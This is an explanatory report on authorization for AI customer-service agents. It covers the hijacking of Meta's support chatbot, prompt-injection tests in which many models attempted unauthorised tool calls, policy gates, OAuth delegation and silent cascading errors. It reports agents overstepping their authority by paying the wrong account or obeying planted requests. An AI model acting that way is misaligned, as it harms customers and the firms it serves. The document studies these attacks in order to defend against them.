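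The count could be too low because Meta's definition would exclude any hijacked accounts that had two-factor authentication. Engadget reports that such accounts were hijacked, and some victims quoted in CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* say the same. However, Krebs on Security reports that the attackers said their method failed against accounts with two-factor authentication. They were advertising the method and had no reason to understate what it could do, so Meta's version is probably right on this point.

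Meta says that when it relaunches the tool, it will compare the supplied address with the account's records before any reset. This is per-call authorization, and it would have stopped these takeovers. But a strict comparison would also refuse everyone who is locked out because they have lost their old mailbox. For those cases, Meta would need other evidence of ownership or staff to examine them.

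### Whether it was prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its developers didn't want it to follow. In the indirect form, an attacker plants the text in a web page, an incoming invoice or something else the agent reads while working for somebody else. Many news reports said hackers had "tricked" Meta's chatbot, which suggests some form of prompt injection.

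Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks the case hardly qualifies, and he seems to be right. The requests came through the intended channel and asked for something the assistant existed to do, so nobody had to override its instructions. A security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compares the attack with the social engineering of human support staff, who can also be talked into giving away an account. That comparison is fair, but this sort of social engineering relies on a false statement of fact ("this is my account"), which any support process has to expect.

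The distinction matters when choosing a defence. A filter for malicious instructions would have found nothing, since an honest user with a new address would write much the same message. A more capable model would not have helped much either, because it would have had to know the address on record and compare the two every time, which a line of code does more reliably.

Meta's explanation, a bug in ordinary code, also suits a company promoting an AI product, and no outsider has confirmed it. But whether the missing comparison belonged in the assistant or in the system behind it, the authorization failure is the same. A program with power over every account used that power for people who had no rights over any of them. Hardy's looser description fits this case better than the formal definition quoted earlier, because that definition assumes an authenticated user and Meta's attackers had not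 proved who they were.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Most firms build an agent's harness on a framework, a software library that supplies the loop, the tool list and the code that turns a tool call into an action. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. He looked for fixed code that checks the actual values in a model's tool call against a policy before the call takes effect, and refuses the call if it can't decide. All three had capability gating by default, but none had such a check.

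LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model wrote, usually validates the shape of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values do not reliably stop it. Developers can also add a human approval step, though this is not the default. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes on whatever values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on a restricted key, which works much like a narrowly scoped token. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of customer, amount and payment.

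To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a refund tool, a tool for changing a merchant's payout account, and a simulation of the merchant's systems. He then gave the agent a fixed tool call that named an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal code executed the call.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Delegation Without Trust*, though the two studies overlap only in LangGraph. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization in any of the three. They also read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, and judged its protection partial. Neither study is disinterested, since Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and Mellafe Zuvic presents a tool of his own, but anyone can check their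 claims against public code.

Defenders of the frameworks could argue that a general-purpose library can't know which customer owns which account, and Mellafe Zuvic largely accepts this. He describes the gap as a design choice that leaves the check to the developer, not as a security flaw in any product. He did not examine the software on Stripe's own servers, which may check more. The practical danger is that a developer who sees validated inputs and a list of permitted tools may conclude that the framework handles authorization.

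### How often models attempt an unauthorised call

Missing checks matter more if models often write bad calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models from his own companion study. In each trial, a model working on a user's task read material in which an attacker had planted a request for a harmful action. The attacker claimed the action was necessary to finish the task.

| Group | Models | Mean share of trials with an unauthorised attempt |
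|---|---|---|
| Cheaper models suited to high volumes | 12 | 0.603 |
| Flagship models | 15 | 0.189 |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt every time. Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but a few others had high rates. The wording of the planted request also had a large effect. In a separate set of paired trials, mistral-large attempted the harmful action in about 3% of cases when the request was crude and in 46% when it seemed to serve the task. In Spanish, one model's rate instead fell from 24% to 4%, although problems with the output format may explain part of that.

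The test counted an attempt whenever the model wrote the forbidden call or revealed a marker planted for the purpose, but the test software blocked any real effect. For an actual loss, the attacker's text must reach the agent, the agent must have the relevant tool and a token that permits its use, and nothing between the tool call and the money may block it. The rates also describe only trials that contained an attack. If one of the firm's 1,000 chats each day contained a planted request of this type, the agent would attempt an unauthorised call about four times a week at the cheaper models' average rate, and a little more than once a week at the flagship models' average.

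The sweep has weaknesses as evidence about the present. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the attacks himself and delivered them in only one way, in single-turn conversations. He gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups. Some of the models, gpt-4o-mini in particular, are old, and he doesn't claim to know which models companies use for customer service. A firm that picks a cheap model to handle a large volume of chats should still take the result seriously, because the sweep found the higher rate for that choice.

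### A policy gate applied to the £120 refund

A policy gate is ordinary code, outside the model, that allows or refuses each tool call before it takes effect. Mellafe Zuvic's version, ScopeGate, compares every proposed call with a policy the firm writes in advance, and no language model takes part in the decision.

Suppose the customer in the chat has identifier 00048213 and the other customer with her name has 00059077. The firm limits each refund to £150, and the billing system records amounts in pence.

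| Stage | Check | Refund to the customer | Refund to the namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this operation? | Passes | Passes |
| Permitted values | Is the identifier on the list for this chat? | Passes | Refused |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a real number from 0 to 15000? | Passes: 12000 | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Has trusted software supplied an idempotency key? | Passes | Not reached |
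| Default refusal | Has the call passed every earlier stage without an error? | Yes: allowed | No: refused |

The second stage is the one the frameworks lack. The fourth requires an identifier for detecting repeats of the same request, but ScopeGate checks only that it is present and leaves the detection to the billing system. The last stage refuses any operation that the policy doesn't cover and any call that makes the gate's own code fail. Engineers call this failing closed.

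The second stage depends on where the list of permitted values comes from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from the model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation. In his main example, the list holds a single payout account, which a merchant can specify once, but a support desk has a different permitted customer in every chat. If the customer logged in before the chat began, the firm's software can put her identifier on the list, and the refund to the namesake fails, as the table shows.

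But the customer in the running case gave only a name. If the agent looks her up, picks her namesake and adds the namesake's identifier to the list, the gate will approve the mistake. If the firm lists all 200,000 customers to avoid this problem, the namesake's identifier will also pass. ScopeGate can enforce a decision about who is in the chat only after something else has made it.

The published procedure compares each amount with the limit separately and keeps no running total, so an agent could still get around the limit by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. Like a fixed workflow, the gate protects only the calls that pass through it.

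### What the ScopeGate tests establish

Mellafe Zuvic tested the gate in three main ways. He wrote 48 unauthorised calls designed to get past it, and the gate refused them all. This exercise also exposed a fault in an earlier prototype, which had allowed a malformed amount past the money ceiling. He then set a language model to attack the gate over 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal so that it could adapt. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, none of which succeeded. Nine of the other rounds produced malformed calls and two produced legitimate ones. Finally, he sent ten legitimate calls, all of which the gate allowed.

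These results show that the code does what its author intended on the cases he tried. They come from one person testing his own tool, with simulated payments and no real customers. The zeros are also less surprising than they look, because the permitted list in the payment scenario had only one account, and any correctly written comparison would refuse every other account. Mellafe Zuvic says the figures hold only for these attacks and this number of rounds.

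Ten legitimate calls are too few to show much about how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work. A gate that refused 26% of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in twenty, so by the usual one-sided 95% standard, the test can't rule out a true rate as high as about 26%. At the firm in the running example, that could mean up to 260 wrongly refused refunds a day. The real figure is probably much lower if the policy is simple, but the test can't establish that. The ten calls also weren't a random sample of the odd requests that customers make.

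### Permitted calls that are wrong

ScopeGate would have allowed the 15% discount that an agent offered to a customer who had asked to cancel her subscription, because the operation is on the list, the customer is the right one and the amount is within the limit. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, even when it is incomplete.

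O'Reilly's remedy is to compare the proposed action with evidence independent of the agent. If the agent proposes a 50% discount, a query of the firm's database can show that the customer's tariff allows no more than 15%. A 15% discount would pass that check even if the customer had asked to cancel, so a separate program classifies the customer's original message, which can be as simple as searching for phrases about cancelling. If the program labels the message a cancellation and the agent proposes a discount, the software stops the call.

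For vaguer messages, which need a looser check, O'Reilly proposes showing a second, small model only the proposed action and having it infer what the customer must have wanted. If the inference differs too much from the real message, a person takes over. O'Reilly accepts that this will produce more false alarms, reasoning that the harm from a needless referral is known and limited, which may not be true of a wrong action. The article reports no measurements, and referrals can add up quickly. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action in 10 of the 1,000 daily cases. A check that catches 8 of them and also flags 2% of the 990 sound ones would stop about 28 cases a day, about 20 of them needlessly.

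The evidence also varies in quality. Billing records and a login session are independent of the chat, but a classifier reads the same message as the agent and may misread it in the same way. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns a company's written policy into gates, accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. Those messages are a proper source for consent, which only the customer can give, but a poor source for identity, as Salesforce's engineer showed with his "very verified email".

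NOMOS also limits each consent to one attempt. If the customer agrees to a change and the call fails, the agent must ask again before retrying. This prevents the agent from using one consent for a series of calls that increasingly differ from what the customer approved.

### Measurements of checks against records

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) has the most informative test of record checks. It used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy and changes records in a database. Like the billing API in the running case, the airline's tools accept any well-formed change, even one that the policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

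The researchers added four gates, each a small piece of code that reads the database before a change. The most important one checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of such a check. A customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking, and the agent proposes the cancellation. The stored record shows that the booking is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance, so the gate blocks the call and returns the reason, which the agent can then explain to the customer.

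The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The gain came mainly from tasks where a gate had blocked a call. Even in those tasks, the agent succeeded in only a third of runs, because blocking a wrong call doesn't give the agent the right one. With a newer model, gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test and describe the result as only suggestive.

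The four gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate fired 161 times and was right every time, while another was right only 5% of the times it fired. Both were short, deterministic programs written by the same people for the same benchmark, so a firm can't assume that a rule is accurate because it is simple. It has to count each gate's false alarms separately, since an average over all four would have hidden the inaccurate one.

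Reddy and colleagues also tried the gates on retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules, and found little benefit. This fits the argument for moving checks into the API. An external gate mainly helps a firm that can't change the API or hasn't yet.

Unlike ScopeGate, their gates fail open. If a gate's code crashes, the original call goes ahead, so a faulty gate doesn't block legitimate work. This is reasonable for an experiment on task success but seems wrong for refunds, because an attacker who can make the gate crash could switch off the protection.

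Some rules depend on the conversation as well as on records, such as a rule that the customer must have asked for the change. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check the records and a second model to check the conversation. The second model answers fixed yes-or-no questions by estimating the probability of "yes", and the gate treats an answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. On τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight agents. On the airline tasks, it rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

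That system also raised false alarms. Its developers switched off one check, meant to catch agents that hand the customer to a person too early, for the airline tasks because it had flagged 26% of hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly. After the gate has rejected two proposals for a change, it lets the next one through without checking. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but an attacker would only need to make it try three times, so the system is better understood as an aid to reliability than as a security barrier.

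### Outside tests of comparable gates

Only ScopeGate's author appears to have evaluated it, but other researchers have tested two comparable systems, Progent and CaMeL. Progent is close to ScopeGate in design. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes it as a policy that restricts which tools an agent may call and which values those calls may carry. CaMeL is stricter, because one model call produces a plan from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside text, and the agent may then use tools only as that plan allows.

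*SecureClaw* (2026) ran both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |

SecureClaw promotes its own rival system, which it reports did better than Progent on attacks and equally well on ordinary tasks. Both programs also had to be adapted to the benchmark. The completion figures include tasks that the agent would have failed without any gate, so they overstate how many failures the gates caused. Still, the program that stopped every attack completed half as many ordinary tasks as the other, which is a large difference in the expected direction.

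*INFUSE* (2026) reports a worse result for Progent. The agents in the study type free-form commands into an operating system instead of filling in the fields of a tool call, so the researchers had to rebuild Progent's rules. Useful work fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured, with no measurable gain in security. The researchers say the finding applies only to their adaptation. It probably has little bearing on a refund tool with three named fields, where a rule can refer directly to the customer and the amount. But it suggests that value checks work best when the API provides distinct values to check.

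Fixed policies can also prevent agents from completing later requests in a conversation. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), the researchers gave agents two tasks in succession, with no attack. When the policy from the first request stayed in place, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions. When the system derived a new policy for each request, the agent completed it in 41 of 60. The customer in the running case also makes two requests, and a policy written only for her double charge would block her change of address.

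If a model derives a policy from each request, this reintroduces the danger that Mellafe Zuvic's rule is meant to exclude. The same paper examines what happens when an agent replaces a long conversation with a summary that still contains hostile text. It measures whether the next policy shifts towards the attacker's goal, and whether it shifts far enough to permit the attacker's call. A firm can avoid this for common combinations, such as a refund and a new address, by writing a policy for each combination in advance. It has to refuse requests it did not foresee, pass them to a person, or let a model help decide its own permissions.

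## Carrying a customer's authority across several services

A policy gate beside the agent can check that a refund is for the customer in the chat. The billing system can't repeat that check unless the call identifies the customer, and often the call identifies only the program that made it.

Suppose the customer in the running example logs in before she opens the chat, so the firm knows her as 00048213. Her namesake is still 00059077. The agent now sends its calls to an integration service, a program that forwards each one to the identity, case-management or billing system. A refund request therefore makes two hops, from the agent to the integration service and from there to billing.

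### Three ways to identify the caller

With shared service accounts, each program logs in as itself. The agent uses one credential for all its chats, and the integration service uses another for all its calls to billing. Billing can check only that the integration service may issue refunds. Its log shows the same caller for every case, so an investigator who finds a mistaken refund on the namesake's account needs other records to trace it to a chat.

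The firm's software could instead forward the token the customer received when she logged in. Billing would identify the caller as 00048213 and could refuse a refund to any other account. But customers normally can't issue refunds to themselves, so the call would fail unless the firm gave every customer that right. The agent could also do everything else she can do on the firm's website. Its actions would be logged as hers, so if she later disputed an address change that the agent had got wrong, the firm's records would show that she had made it.

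Delegation means giving another party a limited part of one's authority to act on one's behalf. A delegated token identifies both the customer and the program acting for her, so the billing service can require that the program is allowed to issue refunds and that the account belongs to the customer. This suits refunds because the power to pay comes from the firm, while the claim to the money comes from the customer.

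| | Shared service accounts | Customer's own token | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller that the integration service sees | Support agent | Customer 00048213 | Support agent, for 00048213 |
| Caller that the three systems see | Integration service | Customer 00048213 | Integration service, for 00048213 |
| What billing can check | Whether the service may issue refunds | Whether the account is the caller's | Both |
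| Who issued the refund, according to billing's log | Integration service | The customer | Integration service, for the customer, after a request from the agent |
| Refund to the namesake | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Both refusals depend on billing comparing the account in the request with the customer in the token. A billing system that checks only the token's validity and scope could still pay the namesake.

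### Exchanging one token for another

Many APIs use OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access without handing over a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), describe how a program can trade one token for another. The standard is also known as RFC 8693, its number in the series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. For the refund, the exchange works as follows:

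1. The agent's harness holds the customer's login token and a token of its own.
2. It sends both to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and states which service it wants to call and with what scope.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this customer. The customer's token can include a statement naming a program that may do so.
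4. The authorization server issues a new token with the customer as its subject and the agent as the "current actor".

The integration service then makes a similar exchange to get a token for billing. That token names the integration service as the current actor and can list the agent as an earlier one. In the standard's example, the new token expires after a minute.

The request doesn't have to include the agent's own token, but leaving it out results in what Jones and colleagues call impersonation: the service that receives the new token can't distinguish the agent from the customer. The same would be true if the firm had forwarded the customer's login token, although the new token may have a narrower scope.

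The token lists earlier actors for information only, and a service must not use them to decide whether to allow a call. Billing's log could therefore show that a refund began in the public chat, but a billing system that follows the standard couldn't lower the refund limit for that reason. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the firm cancels the customer's login, the token for billing may keep working until it expires, unless the firm has built its own way to cancel both.

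### What "refunds:write" leaves out

A delegated token identifies the customer, but its scope may still be just "refunds:write", which covers a £10,000 refund as well as a £1 one. The firm could define a separate scope for each customer, but with 200,000 customers it would need 200,000 scopes, and these still wouldn't limit the amount or the case.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9396, defines a more detailed format for authorization requests. A scope can express "read access to the profile" but not "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", so the program sends a structured description of the action it needs permission for. The main example describes a payment of €123.50 and includes the payee's name and account number. A firm could define a similar description for refunds.

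| Question | Scope "refunds:write" | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| Which operation? | Refund | Refund |
| Whose account? | Not stated | 00048213 |
| How much? | Not stated | £120 |
| For which charge? | Not stated | The second of the two charges |
| For which case? | Not stated | The double-charge complaint |

The authorization server must reject a description that has an unknown type, an unknown or missing field, or an invalid value. It uses a valid description to ask the user for consent, and the API then helps enforce what the user agreed to.

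A carelessly written description can still grant too much, because it allows every listed action on every listed item. Suppose the agent needs to read the customer's card details and change her address. If it asks for "read" and "change" on "card" and "address" in one description, it can also change the card. To avoid this, it has to send two descriptions, one for each task.

Each API defines its own fields, so Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no standard way to compare two descriptions of permissions and determine which allows more. This is a problem when an agent hands part of a task to another program, because the authorization server should grant the second program no more access than the first had. To check this, the server needs separate comparison rules for each type of request.

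The format was developed partly for banking, where a customer consents to a payment from her own account. A refund is the firm's money, so her consent can't establish that the firm owes it. She may also not notice that the account is wrong. If the agent fills in the description and asks her to approve "£120 to account 00059077", she would have to know her own customer number to spot the mistake.

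### Keeping the details fixed along the chain

A value can change at each new exchange. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that fixes the details of a request for the whole chain. The service that first receives a request from outside requests this token from a central token service. The token identifies the transaction, the customer and the program that requested it, and preferably includes values that must stay the same. In the draft's example, these values describe an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. All the internal services receive the same signed token, so they can detect any alteration.

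A token for the refund could fix the customer number at 00048213 and the amount at £120. If the model later put customer number 00059077 in a tool call, the billing service could compare the two numbers and refuse the call.

The scheme suits a share order better than a support chat, because an order arrives complete, while the details of a refund emerge over several messages, perhaps an hour apart. Tokens in the draft are meant to last minutes at most, and its example token lasts six. The firm would have to wait until ordinary code had found the duplicate charge before issuing the token, and might have to issue another if the customer was slow to reply.

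The token is also valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems that share the same security controls. If an outside vendor runs the case-management system under its own controls, the firm needs a different token for that call. A separate draft, IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds fields that identify the agent and the person or system that started its work.

### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

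The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a tool server to accept only tokens issued for that server (*Authorization*, 2026) and forbids it to pass the agent's token on to another API (*Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). If the integration service is an MCP server, it can't forward the customer's token to billing and needs a separate token for billing.

However, these MCP rules don't appear to require the separate token to name the customer. A server that calls billing with its own service account seems to comply, but that call again identifies only a program, not the customer.

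MCP's method of adding permissions also tends to produce broad tokens. An agent starts with a few scopes. When a server refuses a call because a scope is missing, the agent should request that scope along with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. In the running example, the agent would add "refunds:write" at the third call and a scope for address changes at the fourth. By the fifth call, its token would cover every kind of operation it had performed so far. A server can reduce the risk somewhat by basing the required scope on the values in a call, such as by requiring a special scope for refunds above £100.

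Authorization is optional in MCP, and many servers don't use it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40% of 7,973 live remote servers offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The study came out before MCP's July revision, which is stricter but helps only where operators follow it.

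### Which of these a firm can use now

| Mechanism | What it adds to the refund | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Names the customer and the acting program | Proposed Standard, January 2020 |
| Detailed authorization requests | State the account, amount and case | Proposed Standard, May 2023 |
| Transaction tokens | Keep those values fixed along the chain | Draft, version 11, July 2026 |
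| MCP authorization | Ties each token to one tool server | Current revision, 28 July 2026; optional |

"Proposed Standard" is the IETF's first level of approval, and many widely used protocols never go beyond it. The IETF's page for the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, last updated on 21 August, shows that the working group plans to submit it for approval in December. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms that the MCP revision took effect on its planned date and that Anthropic is still rolling out support across its products.

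Two other proposals, both individual drafts, address how these pieces fit together. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications supply the necessary components but no consistent way to record who is acting for whom across different types of token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and checking the delegation path from one exchange to the next, and propose six ways to do it. McGuinness's draft will expire on 1 November unless he renews it. For now, a firm that wants to trace authority through several vendors' systems has to agree on many of the details with each vendor.

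### Calls that are safe alone and dangerous together

Even a complete token describes only one call, and some losses come from two calls that each look legitimate. Suppose a thief has logged in as the customer. He asks the agent to change her postal address and then to send the £120 refund by cheque, saying her card has expired. The firm permits both calls because customers often have good reasons to make them.

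| Time | Call | What the system knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The identity system replaces the address | Both addresses, but nothing about a refund |
| 10:05 | Billing posts a £120 cheque to the address on file | The charge and the current address, but not when the address changed |

A rule to stop this might limit refunds to the card used for the payment if the customer's contact details have changed in the past 14 days, unless staff have confirmed the change through the old details.

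Neither system can enforce this rule alone. At 10:02 the identity system has no refund to stop, and in billing the address looks the same whether it is three minutes or ten years old. The rule needs a history that both systems share. The identity system could store the date of the last change and let billing read it, or a gate in front of both systems could record each change and check that record before each refund.

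That history has to include changes that customers make on the website and staff make by phone. Otherwise the thief could change the address online and ask the agent only for the refund. The gate must also search the history by customer instead of by chat or transaction, since the thief could request the address change and the refund in separate chats.

He could also request the refund first and change the address afterwards. If billing prints its cheques overnight, the cheque would still go to the new address. To prevent this, the firm would have to set the cheque's postal address when it approves the refund, or block address changes while a cheque is pending.

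The rule would inconvenience some honest customers. If 30 of the 1,000 daily cases combined a recent move with a refund by cheque, and one was fraudulent, staff would check 29 honest customers to stop one thief. The rule would not stop the namesake's refund in the running example, because that refund goes to the card used for the payment.

### How far a compromised agent can reach

Two recent studies tested how well delegated authority works when an attacker controls part of the chain. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose survey of agent frameworks was described earlier, also built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools and checks every call. They assume that the attacker controls everything the model writes. When a main agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the broker issues a new token that grants no more authority than the main agent has. The token expires quickly and works only for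 the program that received it.

| Test | One broad credential for all agents | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four types of attack | All succeed | All fail |
| Actions within reach of a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 (mean of 2,000 random scenarios) | 8,100 | 1.5 |
| Forged tokens accepted | Not tested | 0 of 200,000 |

The forgery result is weak evidence of the broker's security, because any correct signature check would have rejected all 200,000 tokens. They were random strings or altered copies of real tokens, and guessing a valid signature by chance is practically impossible. The 11 attacks aimed at the broker's own design are more informative, and the broker resisted all of them. In a further test, a stolen token worked for an attacker who could also impersonate the program it belonged to. The researchers had expected this, and it means that the broker is only as secure as the method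 programs use to prove their identity.

The figures for reach also follow largely from the setup, because the broad credential covers all 8,100 actions by definition and a token for a small task covers only that task. The researchers put less weight on the size of the reduction than on how a sub-agent's reach no longer grows with the firm's systems. In the running example, a hijacked refund agent could harm any of 200,000 customers with a service account, but only one with a token for a single account.

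The tests did not use a live model, and nobody has yet connected the broker to the frameworks in the survey. The paper also compares nine standards against eight requirements, including narrower authority at each hop and fast cancellation, and finds that none meets all eight. The ratings are based on the researchers' own reading of the specifications. The paper rates MCP twice, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, cancellation and audit records.

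Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) used a live model in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, a supervisor program passes each task to a Researcher agent, which gathers information, and then to a Validator, which approves or rejects the task. An Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records. The team ran 60 test tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, with three random seeds.

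The Executor required a signed token that was valid for one use and one task, and it separately checked the action against a policy. In the main attack, a malicious routine replaced the Validator, forged its approvals and held the key for signing tokens. Every unsafe task went through without the two protections, and none did with both. The researchers then tested each protection separately, using one seed.

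| Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 |
| Signed token only | 24 of 24 |
| Policy check only | 0 of 24 |
| Both | 0 of 24 |

The signed token made no difference because the attacker could sign tokens too. A signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether the action is permissible. Tokens should still prevent forgery and reuse by an attacker without the key, but the study didn't test that case.

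Using one seed for this comparison is probably a minor weakness. The forged approval doesn't depend on a model's output, and the share of unsafe tasks carried out in the main tests was the same for all three seeds. A bigger problem is that the policy was right about all 60 tasks. One version copied the test's labels, and the same research group wrote the other by hand. A company's real policy will have gaps, and the study can't show how many unsafe actions would get through them.

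A second attack planted a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. No unsafe task went through even without the protections, so this attack provides little evidence of whether they work. With the protections on, the false approval led the Validator to block 49% of the safe tasks. Safin and colleagues added another model call to remove such claims before they reached the Validator, which cut the figure to 7%. The Validator then approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (about 4%), and the protections stopped all three. These few cases are arguably the most realistic evidence in the study, because the model made the mistake itself.

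### Administration, old systems and mistaken calls

Narrow tokens give a firm more to administer. With five calls per case and two hops per call, 1,000 cases a day would need 10,000 tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi measured 5.4 microseconds per exchange on a laptop, so 10,000 exchanges would take about a twentieth of a second, not counting network delays. They expect the main burden to be running the broker and the identity systems. Staff also have to define the fields for each operation and decide which programs may act for which customers. An outage of the token service could stop every chat.

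The firm can reduce this work by using detailed tokens only for calls that move money or change contact details, and delegated tokens with ordinary scopes for the rest. An extension to the Model Context Protocol lets an organisation grant access to tool servers centrally through its identity provider. Users then don't have to authorise each server separately, but permission to use a billing server still doesn't specify a particular refund.

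Older systems may accept only one broad credential. The firm can put a gateway in front of such a system to check the delegated token, confirm that it matches the customer and amount in the request, and then make the call with the broad credential. Other programs that have the credential can bypass the gateway, so the firm should replace the credential when it installs the gateway. Billing's log will still show only the gateway as the caller, so the gateway has to keep its own log linking each refund to a customer and an agent. If billing has a free reference field, the gateway also has to write the case number there.

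A correctly delegated token can still permit a mistaken call. If the customer's two £120 charges were for separate purchases, a refund would be wrong even though the token specified the right person, account and amount. The server still needs to check for a duplicate charge.

Like a policy gate, delegation can't correct a wrong identification. If the firm in the original story had issued a token based on the agent's choice of record, the token would have identified the namesake, and every later service would have accepted it as valid. The logs would have shown the agent acting for her. To prevent this, the firm should issue customer tokens only after a login or an identity check that the model can't complete on the customer's behalf.

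## How one wrong call spreads without raising an alarm

In the original version of the running example, the customer didn't log in, and the agent picked her namesake's number, 00059077, instead of hers, 00048213. Every later call went through normally.

| Call | Response | State it leaves | What the monitors record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the name | Success, with two records | No record changes, but the agent now works with 00059077 | Identity: a normal search |
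| 2. Open a case | Success, with a case number | The namesake has a complaint she never made | Case management: one new case |
| 3. Refund £120 | Success, with a refund number | The namesake gets back £120 that she rightly paid | Billing: one refund of an ordinary size |
| 4. Change the address | Success | The namesake's post will go to the customer's new home | Identity: one address change |
| 5. Close the case | Success | The complaint counts as resolved | Case management: one quick resolution |

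This is a silent failure, a wrong outcome in which every call reports success and no monitor raises an alert. The firm has paid £120 it didn't owe, and it still owes the customer £120. Her own record still shows two charges, her old address and no complaint.

Neither woman has much reason to act yet. The agent has told the customer that it dealt with everything, and she may know that a card refund takes several days. The namesake may not notice an extra £120 for a while. She will probably notice the address change first, if the firm sends a confirmation to her email or her old address.

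### How a guess becomes a record

The first call returned two records, so the text available to the model showed that the customer's identity was uncertain. The next call received only a customer number, with no sign of that uncertainty. By the fifth call, the agent might write a closing note such as "Customer identified, duplicate charge refunded, address updated". The only trace of the doubt would then be in the chat log, if the firm keeps one.

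Suppose the customer phones nine days later because no refund has arrived. A support worker searches for her name and finds the same two records. Only one has a case, about a double charge of £120, closed on the day she says she used the chat. To confirm that this record is hers, the worker asks for her address. She gives the new one, and it matches the namesake's record because the agent put it there.

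Before the agent's mistake, the two records were equally good candidates, but now the wrong one fits the customer better, so even a careful worker would pick it. The worker sees that billing has refunded £120 and tells the customer to ask her bank. If the worker tries to send the refund again, billing will reject the request because it has already refunded the namesake's only £120 charge. That rejection will look like further proof that the firm has paid. Another AI agent reading the same history would have no better reason to question it.

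If ordinary code filled in a field on the case record for how the firm identified the customer, later readers could see any doubt about the customer's identity. An entry such as "Name only, two matches" would prompt the next person to ask for a date of birth.

OWASP's list of risks for agent applications includes "cascading failures", in which a single fault spreads from agent to agent and does more damage as it goes. In the running case, the fault spreads through the firm's own records, so only one agent is needed.

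### How many cases go wrong

This calculation uses assumed figures. Suppose the agent gets each of the five calls right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong call spoils the case. The chance that all five are right is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so about 49 of the firm's 1,000 daily cases would go wrong.

Suppose also that the APIs' checks catch 60% of those cases and somebody corrects them. About 20 a day still go unnoticed. If the first complaint arrives after nine days, about 180 wrong cases will have built up.

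| Accuracy per call | Chains with all five calls right | Wrong cases a day | Unnoticed a day | Unnoticed after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.4% | 226 | 90 | About 810 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 49 | 20 | About 180 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 5 | 2 | About 18 |

The independence assumption is the weakest. In the running example, the agent makes one real choice, between two records, and then copies the customer number into four more calls. If that choice is wrong, all four calls are wrong too.

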